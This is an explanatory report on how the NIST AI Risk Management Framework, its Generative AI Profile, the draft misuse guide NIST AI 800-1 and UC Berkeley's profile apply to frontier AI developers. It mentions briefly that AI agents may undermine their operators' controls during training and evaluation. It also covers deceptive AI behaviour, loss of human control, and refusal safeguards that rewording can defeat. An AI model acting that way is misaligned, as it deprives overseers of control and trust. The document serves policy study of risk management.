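# Applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to frontier and general-purpose AI developers

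## The NIST framework and why general-purpose models strain it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. On 26 January 2023 it released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Congress had called for the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST held three workshops and released two drafts for public comment while writing it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes its approach as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a bank, a hospital and a software company should all be able to use it.

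A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. A frontier developer is a company that builds such models at or near the highest capability available. NIST did not write the AI RMF specifically for these companies, and several of the framework's working assumptions suit them poorly.

### Functions, categories and subcategories

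The first part of the framework discusses how to think about AI risk and lists the traits of a trustworthy system, such as safety, reliability, security and privacy. The second part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets out four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that an organisation needs before it can manage risk. The organisation also establishes the context in which a system will operate and identifies the risks there (Map), tests for those risks and tracks them (Measure), and uses the results to monitor and respond to them (Manage).

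NIST intends the Govern function to apply throughout the other three: Map, Measure and Manage. It expects most users to put Govern in place, start on Map, and then move to Measure or Manage, revisiting earlier work as they learn more. NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may change the order or use only some of the categories.

Each function has categories, and each category has numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that the organisation should meet. For example, Govern 2 is the category in the Govern function that covers accountability, and the outcome in Govern 2.1 is that roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk "are documented and are clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization".

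To meet Govern 2.1, a company has to write down who looks for risks, who tests for them and who deals with what the tests find, and make sure its staff know. The subcategory has no rule on whether the people who test a system may also be the people who built it, or on whom they should tell when a test goes badly. A single page might be enough for a ten-person start-up and, on paper, for a frontier developer too.

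Govern has six categories, with 19 subcategories between them:

- Govern 1: The organisation has working policies and procedures for AI risk and fits the effort to its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear in pursuit of its aims.
- Govern 2: Particular teams and people hold responsibility for AI risk and have the training for it, and executives take responsibility for the decisions.
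- Govern 3: People of varied backgrounds and disciplines inform decisions about risk, and the organisation defines who oversees its AI systems.
- Govern 4: Teams put safety first, document the risks of what they build, and have practices for testing, spotting incidents and sharing information.
- Govern 5: The organisation gathers views from outside the team that built a system and feeds them back into the design.
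- Govern 6: The organisation manages the risks that come with other companies' software, data and AI systems, and has a plan for their failure.

### The Playbook and profiles

Outcomes such as Govern 2.1 leave readers unsure what to do next, so NIST publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary. Users can build their own guidance from the suggestions that suit them and send NIST suggestions for others to use.

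A profile adapts the AI RMF to one technology, sector or use, whereas the Playbook offers general help with the framework's outcomes. NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, released on 26 July 2024. It also includes a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. Organizations outside NIST also write profiles, including one for general-purpose models by UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

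### The pending revision and the new vocabulary

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise version 1.0 of the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By February 2026, the Commerce Department was preparing what industry groups called "targeted modifications". ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations had written to the department asking it to keep the framework's core structure and functions. Their members had already spent heavily on implementing it.

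NIST states on its website that it is revising the framework, but it had not published a revised text by early December 2026. The January 2023 version therefore remains current.

Judging by the wording of version 1.0, Govern 3 looks the most likely to be revised, since its heading concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. But it also contains Govern 3.2, which covers how roles are divided between people and AI systems and who oversees the systems. Govern 3.2 has little to do with the White House's objection, so NIST would need to move it elsewhere if it cut the whole category. Any renumbering would also create work for companies and profile writers who cite the outcomes by number.

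A second complication for readers of recent NIST documents is that the US government has changed its word for AI. An executive order that President Trump issued on 29 September 2026, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", in official communications and other non-statutory documents. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, covers the same technologies that federal statute already calls artificial intelligence. So far only the word has changed, but the president also asked officials to propose a new statutory definition.

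The term "super intelligence" can confuse readers because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out. A late-2026 NIST paper on "SI incidents" is about AI in the ordinary sense. The framework has kept its name so far. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which had been retitled by 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

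NIST's centre for frontier AI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety". After the 2026 order, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

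The centre's work is distinct from the AI RMF, which another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, leads. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps develop guidelines and voluntary standards.

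### Where general-purpose models do not fit

The difficulty begins with Map. NIST reasons that risk depends on context, and that without knowing the context, "risk management is difficult to perform". An organisation following Map documents a system's intended purposes, the settings in which people will use it, the kinds of user and the laws that apply (Map 1.1). It also specifies the scope of application (Map 3.3) and estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from evidence such as expected use and past uses in similar contexts (Map 5.1).

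A hospital that wants a system to flag suspicious X-rays knows its patients, its radiologists and which laws apply, and it has a fair idea of the harm a missed tumour would cause. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot identify the users, laws and harms in the same way, because one customer may use the model to draft advertising copy, another to mark homework, and a third person to look for weak points in a company's network. Map 2.1 covers the specific tasks a system will support and the methods behind them, but one of NIST's examples, "generative models", identifies a method without specifying what the model will be used for.

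*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the problem early. It used the EU AI Act's definition of "general-purpose" systems as those that people can adapt to a wide range of applications for which they were not specifically designed. The paper concluded that the capabilities, uses and risks of such systems "are difficult to identify in full". The misfit with the NIST framework follows almost logically from that definition, because a system designed for no particular use has no particular context to map.

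Their definition of "frontier" is less helpful. They borrowed it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which in October 2023 reserved the word for models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that excludes every existing model, including those whose risks companies have to manage today. Defining frontier models as those "at or near the highest capability" avoids the problem.

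A developer can list the most likely uses and the worst misuses of a model, and NIST wants users of the framework to anticipate risks beyond a system's intended use. But the developer is predicting what strangers will do with the model and cannot know when the list is complete.

Many products may also depend on one model, so a flaw in the model can reach all of them at once. NIST recognised in 2023 that the people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the other stages, and that later decisions can undo good intentions at an earlier stage. General-purpose models make this much worse. The developer does not know every product that other firms build on its model, and those firms may know little about how the developer trained it.

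The Core's supply-chain provisions, Govern 6 and Map 4, mostly suit an organisation that brings in third-party software or data and wants to check it. Here the frontier developer is the third party, and the provisions contain little on what a supplier owes the firms downstream. That question was still open nearly four years after NIST released the framework. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work.

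Ee and colleagues warned that more powerful models may show dangerous capabilities that their developers would not have predicted from earlier versions, such as clearly explaining how to make a bioweapon when asked. Unpredicted capabilities disrupt the order of work in the Core. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant, so it may never test for a risk missing from the list. The evidence behind Map 5.1 has a similar weakness, because past uses of similar systems are least informative when a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

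NIST's remedy is for users to keep returning to the Map function as capabilities and contexts change. This works once someone has found the new capability. For a general-purpose model, finding it means testing what the model can do before anyone knows where it will be used.

Some models also pose risks inside the company before release. The Core covers early stages of development. Map leads to an initial decision on whether to design, develop or deploy a system, and Govern 4.1 calls for a safety-first attitude in design and development. But much of Measure concerns deployment. Measure 2.3 covers performance in conditions similar to deployment, and Measure 2.4 covers monitoring "when in production". That is reasonable for most products. A loan-scoring model, for example, doesn't decide anyone's mortgage application while it is on a test server.

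AI agents carry out tasks on computers with some independence. In late 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices cover agents that, without instruction, act in ways that undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Participants in NIST's workshop had also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Because these incidents can occur during training and evaluation, a company that waits until launch is near to assess such a model has started too late.

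A frontier developer can still benefit considerably from the framework. Govern depends far less on context than Map does, because a company can assign responsibility, train its staff and involve its executives without knowing what customers will do with the model. Ee and colleagues valued this kind of organisational measure because it offers some protection against risks not yet identified. They compared three ways of organising safety work: by function (as in the AI RMF), by stage of development, and by attackers' tactics. They advised starting with the AI RMF and the guidance others had built around it, because this approach was the most detailed of the three.

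They applied the functional and lifecycle approaches together to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023. They found that the commitments could be improved with stronger governance practices, pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and incident response after deployment. A framework can therefore help identify gaps in such commitments even if it fits general-purpose models imperfectly.

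Ee and colleagues conceded that a list of functions makes it hard to tell which activities matter most, or whether together they cover the threats. They wanted NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to decide which categories frontier developers should prioritize, and then to write a detailed catalogue of safety measures. Their model was SP 800-53, NIST's cybersecurity catalogue, which has about 1,000 controls in 20 families. AI had no comparable catalogue in 2023, and the deletions that the White House ordered in 2025 would not create one.

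## NIST's own guidance for model developers

NIST's Generative AI Profile and its guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models apply more directly to a frontier developer's work than the AI RMF does. The guide reached a second draft in January 2025 and apparently has not been revised or finalized since.

NIST's generative AI profile and its draft guidance on misuse both go back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI and guidelines to help developers test their models and manage the risks. NIST released the finished profile and the first misuse draft on 26 July 2024, and the White House stressed that this met the order's 270-day deadline, according to a notice distributed by Public (2024). President Trump rescinded the order in January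 2025. The profile had always been voluntary, so it lost no legal force, and NIST still lists it among its resources.

### The Generative AI Profile

The profile has the same title as the framework, plus a subtitle, so it is cited as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) or as NIST AI 600-1. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video that imitates its training data. In the profile, NIST uses "generative AI" mainly to mean generative foundation models, so the profile covers most of what frontier developers build. It also covers the many companies that only use such models.

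An open working group that met online shaped the contents. NIST limited the group to four considerations: governance, content provenance (where a piece of content came from and who has altered it), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those four.

NIST defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests one possible way to group them:

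- **Faults in the model or system:** confabulation (confident false statements, often called hallucinations), dangerous or violent recommendations, harmful bias and homogenisation, and poorly vetted components from third parties.
- **Misuse by people:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, abusive imagery, disinformation, hacking, and "human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance on a system.
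- **Effects on society:** environmental damage and the infringement of intellectual property.

Data privacy, the twelfth risk, falls under all three headings. The grouping is loose in other places too, since trusting a chatbot too much is not misuse in the same sense as hacking. NIST listed only risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones.

The suggested actions follow the risks. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported more than 200, and a count of the final tables gives 212: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

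Each action has a number. MS-2.6-007, for example, advises an organisation to evaluate regularly whether people can get around a system's safety measures. "MS" stands for Measure, "2.6" is the subcategory on evaluating a system for safety risks, and "007" marks the seventh action in that subcategory. A separate column links the action to two risks, information security and CBRN information or capabilities. Below the table, NIST lists the kinds of work to which the whole subcategory is relevant, such as deployment, impact assessment and testing.

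For a frontier developer, MS-2.6-007 means having people try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse, and repeating the tests after changes. The action doesn't specify how often to test, how much effort testers should make or how many successful tricks are too many. Most of the 212 actions leave such details to the organisation.

The working group's agenda had a large effect on how the actions are distributed across risks. NIST tagged 31 actions with the CBRN risk and more than 70 with information integrity. Many of the information integrity actions concern watermarks, digital signatures and other ways of tracing content. An action can have several tags, and the counts don't measure how much each action matters. But for a developer mainly worried about biological weapons, much of the profile covers other risks.

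If NIST extended the deletions that the White House ordered for the AI RMF to the profile, they could remove more from the profile than from the framework itself. The profile's definition of information integrity includes disinformation, one of its twelve risks is environmental, and MS-2.12-004 covers carbon offset programmes.

### What the profile adds to Govern, and what it omits

NIST did not write actions for every subcategory. Under Govern, 15 of the 19 have at least one:

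| Category | Subcategories with actions (number of actions) | Subcategories with none |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1: policies and procedures | 1.1 (1), 1.2 (2), 1.3 (7), 1.4 (2), 1.5 (3), 1.6 (3), 1.7 (2) | None |
| Govern 2: accountability | 2.1 (5) | 2.2, 2.3 |
| Govern 3: diversity and human oversight | 3.2 (5) | 3.1 |
| Govern 4: safety culture | 4.1 (3), 4.2 (3), 4.3 (3) | None |
| Govern 5: outside views | 5.1 (2) | 5.2 |
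| Govern 6: third parties | 6.1 (10), 6.2 (7) | None |

The final text omits four Govern subcategories, which cover executive responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3), staff training (2.2), diverse teams (3.1) and feeding outside views back into the design (5.2). It also omits Map 1.5, under which an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, and Manage 1.1, on whether development or deployment should proceed.

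NIST explained that it had concentrated on the working group's four considerations and might add other subcategories later, and it encouraged organisations to keep applying the AI RMF and its Playbook. The omission of these outcomes therefore does not mean NIST thought them unimportant for generative AI. Executives at frontier developers remain as responsible under Govern 2.3 as before, but they get no advice specific to generative AI. The closest guidance is GV-4.1-003, which includes senior leadership among the functions that should oversee a system throughout its life.

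The gap is more awkward at Map 1.5 because other actions depend on that subcategory. Under MG-2.2-001, for instance, organisations compare a system's outputs with a "pre-defined" risk tolerance, and under MG-2.4-004 they tie the criteria for switching a system off to the same tolerance. Govern 1.3 offers some help with setting a tolerance, but a company that skips this step can carry out the later actions against a standard it never wrote down.

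The actions suggested under Govern 2.1 are more useful to a frontier developer. One is to involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks. Another is to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated negative risk to public safety". That is a demanding standard for an employee who suspects that an untested model is dangerous, since the evidence may not exist until someone tests it.

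Two actions under Measure address questions about testing that Govern 2.1 leaves open. NIST advises checking that the people who run exercises such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, are not directly involved in developing the same model (MS-1.3-003). It also advises sharing pre-deployment test results with those who have authority to approve the release (MS-2.3-003).

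Govern 6 has 17 actions, more than any other category except Govern 1. They are mostly steps for buyers, such as drafting contracts, assessing suppliers, keeping a list of approved vendors and planning for a supplier's failure. A frontier developer is the supplier, so it can use them to predict what careful customers will ask for. For example, GV-6.2-007 advises customers to request notice of serious incidents and a clear assignment of liability.

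### The comments on the draft

NIST had published a draft in April 2024 under the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and invited comments until 2 June. It asked whether it should group the risks and whether it could combine or condense the actions.

Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, were among those who replied, writing in their own names. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) recommended arranging the actions in each subcategory by the organisation's maturity. They pointed out that many developers did not yet have an internal audit function or an established risk tolerance, and that some of the actions assumed both. They also wanted NIST to separate actions that a company could take at once, such as opening a complaints hotline, from those that depended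 on immature technology, such as some methods of marking AI-generated content.

Third, they asked NIST to label each action "core" or "non-core". NIST had marked most subcategories in the draft as "foundational", which by the researchers' estimate still left several hundred foundational actions.

NIST did not adopt the ordering by maturity. It did shorten the list, cutting the tables of actions from about 50 pages to 35. But it also removed the "foundational" marks, and the final actions within each subcategory have only serial numbers, with no label for maturity or priority. A start-up and a frontier developer therefore face the same 212 suggestions. Either could choose the easy ones, such as establishing terms of use (GV-4.2-001), and accurately say that it uses the profile.

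For frontier developers, Murray and colleagues' argument is stronger than the case for leaving the order open. These companies are few and well funded, and a top level of maturity would have given outsiders something definite to expect of them. However, a ranking might have turned into the checklist that NIST warns against in the AI RMF.

NIST's response to the other comments was mixed. The researchers suggested adding six risks: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, election interference, and loss of human control over AI. The final profile still has twelve risks, and none of the six has its own heading.

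NIST moved in the opposite direction on deception. Its draft defined human-AI configuration to include misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". Murray and colleagues objected that this category combined problems with quite different remedies, such as people's aversion to automation and a model's capacity to deceive. NIST made the final definition tidier only by removing the misaligned goals and the deceptive behaviour.

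They also wanted more prominence for thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer would pause. They found only one action on thresholds in the draft, about minimum standards for approving a deployment. NIST kept it with slightly different wording and moved it to Govern 1.3, the subcategory on risk tolerance. That is a more logical place for it, though it is still only one of seven actions there.

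### The draft on misuse: NIST AI 800-1

The second document, NIST AI 800-1, is narrower and suits frontier developers better. The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2025. The executive order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

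The guide is about people who deliberately use such a model to cause harm, by developing a weapon, attacking computer networks or generating sexual images of children, for example. It is addressed mainly to the company that first develops the model, because that company knows most about the design and controls how others first get access. The institute set seven objectives:

1. **Identify potential misuse risk.** The developer has to understand how a malicious actor might exploit the model. This is difficult to do in advance, because the amount of data and computing power is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.
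2. **Plan to manage misuse risk.** The planning comes early, before the developer has measured the risk of a particular deployment.
3. **Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.** Physical security and cybersecurity protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Cloud companies that host the model should match their protection to the risk.
4. **Measure misuse risk.** Cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. The most realistic tests, such as making a volatile substance, may be too dangerous or unethical to run.
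5. **Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.** Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, for example, but such safeguards are often brittle, and rewording the request may be enough to defeat them.
6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.** Companies that distribute models can write terms of service that restrict misuse, watch for violations and report the evidence.
7. **Disclose misuse risk management practices.** This includes sharing information with the other companies in the supply chain, who may inherit the risk from the original model.

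The institute listed practices and more detailed recommendations for each objective. These are examples, and a developer may meet an objective in any way it considers appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

The guide applies only to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a particular model introduces. A chatbot adds little risk by repeating instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, but it may add a good deal by correcting the mistakes that a novice would make in following them. The size of the marginal risk also depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A developer that compares each new model with rivals already on the market could find a small increase each time, even as the total risk grows over several generations.

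Several industry and policy groups commented on the first draft. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report misuse after deployment and for attention to systems in which several AI agents interact. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed, and to allow for differences between models.

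The second draft, released on 15 January 2025, added two appendices that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse, according to the official notice reproduced by FR Tracker. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the expanded guidance for other companies in the supply chain and the greater detail on timing. That guidance now covers eight groups in the supply chain, from cloud providers to ordinary users. AI Alliance, which had also commented, claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

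The U.S. AI Safety Institute came close to granting SIIA's request by acknowledging that current science may not allow some objectives to be fully met. In those cases, the practices serve mainly as steps towards the objectives. The institute also noted that members of the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases or the companies involved, which is a looser arrangement than a dedicated reporting mechanism.

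NIST seems never to have finalised the guide. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still showed no adoption in December 2025. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), as updated in March 2026, also calls it a draft. Another article on the same website as Werner's says NIST finalised the guide in mid-2025, but no NIST announcement appears to support that.

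A frontier developer therefore has a broad, finished profile and a detailed misuse guide that is unfinished. Neither has much on unintended harm from a model, since the profile omits misaligned goals and the misuse guide excludes accidental harm. The incident practices of October 2026 partly address this gap.

### From written guidance to testing

While the misuse guide stalled, the centre focused more on testing models itself. It had made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated theirs to match the priorities of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes these five companies as all the major frontier developers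 in the US, which leaves out Meta.

Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards. A test of the public version might only show that it refuses to answer. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some work can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

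Classified testing helps with two of the difficulties listed in the misuse guide: knowledge of how to build a biological weapon is closely guarded, and a company may have nobody qualified to judge whether its model's advice would work. The government has experts who can judge this. The two appendices added to the guide in 2025 cover the centre's testing priorities, so the testing continues part of the same programme.

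Testing a model can reveal a dangerous capability, but it cannot replace the rest of the framework because it doesn't show whether an executive is responsible for the release decision or whether employees can safely report a concern. The centre's announcement mentions no test result that would delay a release, and describes the expected effect as "voluntary product improvements".

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the collaboration would include testing the company's models and assessing their safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes how the centre has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test a model without exposing confidential data.

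Tom's Hardware noted reports in May that the administration might use an executive order to make review before release mandatory. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anyone can check a company's claims against the profile's 212 actions, but not against an unpublished framework.

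The centre is fragile. It has no permanent basis in law, and its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

The Associated Press (AP) reported these details in November, in a story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure or deference to industry could alter the findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

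The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped.

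## The Berkeley profiles for general-purpose and agentic AI

A group at UC Berkeley proposed an AI RMF profile for general-purpose models in 2022, while NIST was still drafting the framework. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) focused on events that could do catastrophic harm to society. NIST had acknowledged such risks in a 2021 concept paper, but it wanted guidance that organisations could act on. The four authors assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write this guidance, so they drafted sections that NIST could insert into version 1.0. These covered unintended uses and misuses, catastrophic-risk factors, human rights, and the reporting of risks and incidents.

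Each piece had to be small enough to draft and review quickly, and separate enough that NIST could reject one without losing the others. It also had to stay usable for about ten years. When nobody could yet measure a risk, a company should at least be able to document what it had done so that someone else could check it.

A full profile for general-purpose AI needed more research than that, so the authors recommended that NIST develop one later. They argued that only a few large general-purpose systems existed, so a separate profile would let NIST expect more of their developers without burdening the makers of many narrower systems. The profile could also address risks early in development, before anyone knew what each system would be used for. NIST had a precedent in its cybersecurity profile on ransomware, a problem in every industry.

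UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) published version 1.0 of its profile for general-purpose AI in November 2023, eight months before NIST released its Generative AI Profile. CLTC published version 1.1 in January 2025.

### Authors, comments and standing

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) expanded the guidance for version 1.1. Its eight authors include all four from the 2022 proposal, and most of the eight are listed under the centre's AI Security Initiative. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the work.

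The authors took ideas from published research and from specialists in AI safety, security, ethics and policy. They held virtual workshops and interviews with invited participants, and posted drafts online for public comment. Some organisations that develop large models responded. The acknowledgements name about 100 people, including Shaun Ee, who had compared ways of organising frontier safety work, and Jonas Schuett, who had commented on NIST's own draft profile. Readers can't tell from the list who asked for what, or which requests the authors turned down.

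The profile has no official standing, and no company has to follow it. The Berkeley team calls it a "community Profile", separate from NIST's own work, and describes it as part of "soft law", meaning norms that companies have some incentive to follow and that regulators can draw on when writing binding rules. The team's Tech Policy Press article, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, called for such standards to become mandatory for developers, and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

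The intended readers are mainly developers of large, state-of-the-art models. But Barrett and colleagues define "developer" broadly, so the guidance applies to organisations of any size, whether or not they publish their models' weights. It also applies to research projects and to models that a company plans to use only internally. Covering these is sensible because anyone with access to a model can misuse it, including the company's own staff.

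### How the guidance builds on NIST's text

The profile has four tables, one for each function of the AI RMF, which cover the framework subcategory by subcategory. They give guidance for general-purpose models and a list of further resources beside each outcome. Some of the guidance is excerpted from NIST's Playbook, where the authors thought the material particularly valuable for these developers. Version 1.1 added excerpts from NIST AI 600-1, a few of them shortened. NIST's words are in italics, and the authors' own guidance is in ordinary type. The profile uses "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility.

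Govern 1.7, on retiring AI systems safely, has all three kinds of guidance. The Playbook excerpt recommends a policy that covers, among other things, other systems that depend on the retired one. The excerpt from AI 600-1 adds users' emotional entanglement with the system. The Berkeley guidance warns that a developer whose model weights have been published or leaked cannot retire the systems that other people build with them. This problem rarely arises when, for example, a bank replaces its loan-scoring model.

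Other entries contain less guidance. The entry on keeping an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) has no original guidance. The entries on staff training (Govern 2.2) and executive responsibility (Govern 2.3), for which AI 600-1 has no actions, rely on the Playbook and pointers to other entries.

The Berkeley guidance has more on Govern 3.1, which covers diverse teams and is another gap in AI 600-1. It recommends that security, legal, ethics, marketing, sales and other staff help identify a model's potential uses and misuses. For the most serious scenarios, it suggests adding social scientists and historians, who may notice risks that arise from how AI interacts with other parts of society.

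The profile improves on the AI RMF mainly in the timing of the work. Under Govern 1.5, developers identify possible uses during planning and design, and look for misuses at every major stage. They repeat both at key milestones or at regular intervals, such as once a year, whichever comes first. For the largest models, they also return to Map after training, when they know more about what the model can do. According to the profile, a fresh risk assessment is especially valuable before the next frontier training run.

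Under Manage 1.3, developers increase computing power, data or model size in steps and test the model after each increase. The profile acknowledges research suggesting that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models would have been partly visible in smaller ones if researchers had used different metrics. It gives this as a reason to test early, when responding is likely to be easier.

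The Berkeley schedule makes NIST's advice to keep returning to the Map function specific enough for frontier developers to use in planning, but the schedule still depends on someone thinking of the right test.

### The minimum expectations

The authors regard nine steps as the baseline for anyone using the profile. Other entries are for organisations that want to do more. The steps are:

- **Manage 1.1:** When deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment, or a major investment, the developer checks or updates the other steps and takes the results into account.
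- **Govern 2.1:** The developer takes responsibility for risk work that it has the information or ability to do usefully, or can do substantially better than others in the supply chain.
- **Map 1.5:** It sets risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks.
- **Map 1.1:** It identifies reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts, such as help with building weapons or harm to people's fundamental rights.
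- **Map 5.1:** It identifies whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm, for example because the same error occurs in many critical systems at once.
- **Measure 1.1:** It uses red teams and extensive interaction with the model to find dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and other unexpected properties.
- **Measure 1.1 and 3.2:** It keeps track of important risks that it cannot yet measure, such as the risk that it has given the model the wrong objective.
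- **Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4:** It applies controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits, gradual scale-up and staged release.
- **Govern 4.2:** It includes the risks it has found in its reports to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities. Model cards and system cards, which are documents describing a model or system and its limitations, are one way to do this.

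The Berkeley profiles also recommend that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. Much of this record should be public. Developers may withhold details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them.

The nine steps are close to what Murray and colleagues had wanted NIST to label "core." They include Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1, which AI 600-1 omits, so a company that followed only NIST's generative AI actions could miss Berkeley's minimum expectations for setting thresholds and deciding whether to proceed.

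Which NIST subcategory a developer uses for a task matters less. One that sets its thresholds under Govern 1.3, for example, can apply the Berkeley guidance there instead of under Map 1.5.

The baseline is still loose. It sets no minimum amount of red-teaming, and developers apply the controls only "as appropriate". An outsider could check whether a company had set thresholds and published a system card, but would find it harder to show that its testing had been too brief. The step under Manage 1.1 is the most useful safeguard against this, because a developer that takes it seriously has to review the other eight steps before spending more money on a model.

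Version 1.1 came with a quick guide, a crosswalk to standards and regulations, and a retrospective test that applied the draft guidance to existing models. Under Govern 2.1, the profile suggests that developers consider the Three Lines of Defence, a way of dividing risk duties within a company.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Barrett and colleagues describe best practice for general-purpose models as "relatively nascent". They relied on published research, industry practice and comments on their drafts, and ultimately on their own judgment. One of their industry examples is OpenAI's list of ways people might misuse GPT-2, an early language model it announced in 2019. The list apparently influenced which uses OpenAI later prohibited for GPT-3.

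Using such examples helps keep the guidance realistic, since at least one company has already done what it recommends. But the leading developers are also the profile's main audience. If the profile relies too much on their current practice, the minimum it sets may be close to what they would have done anyway.

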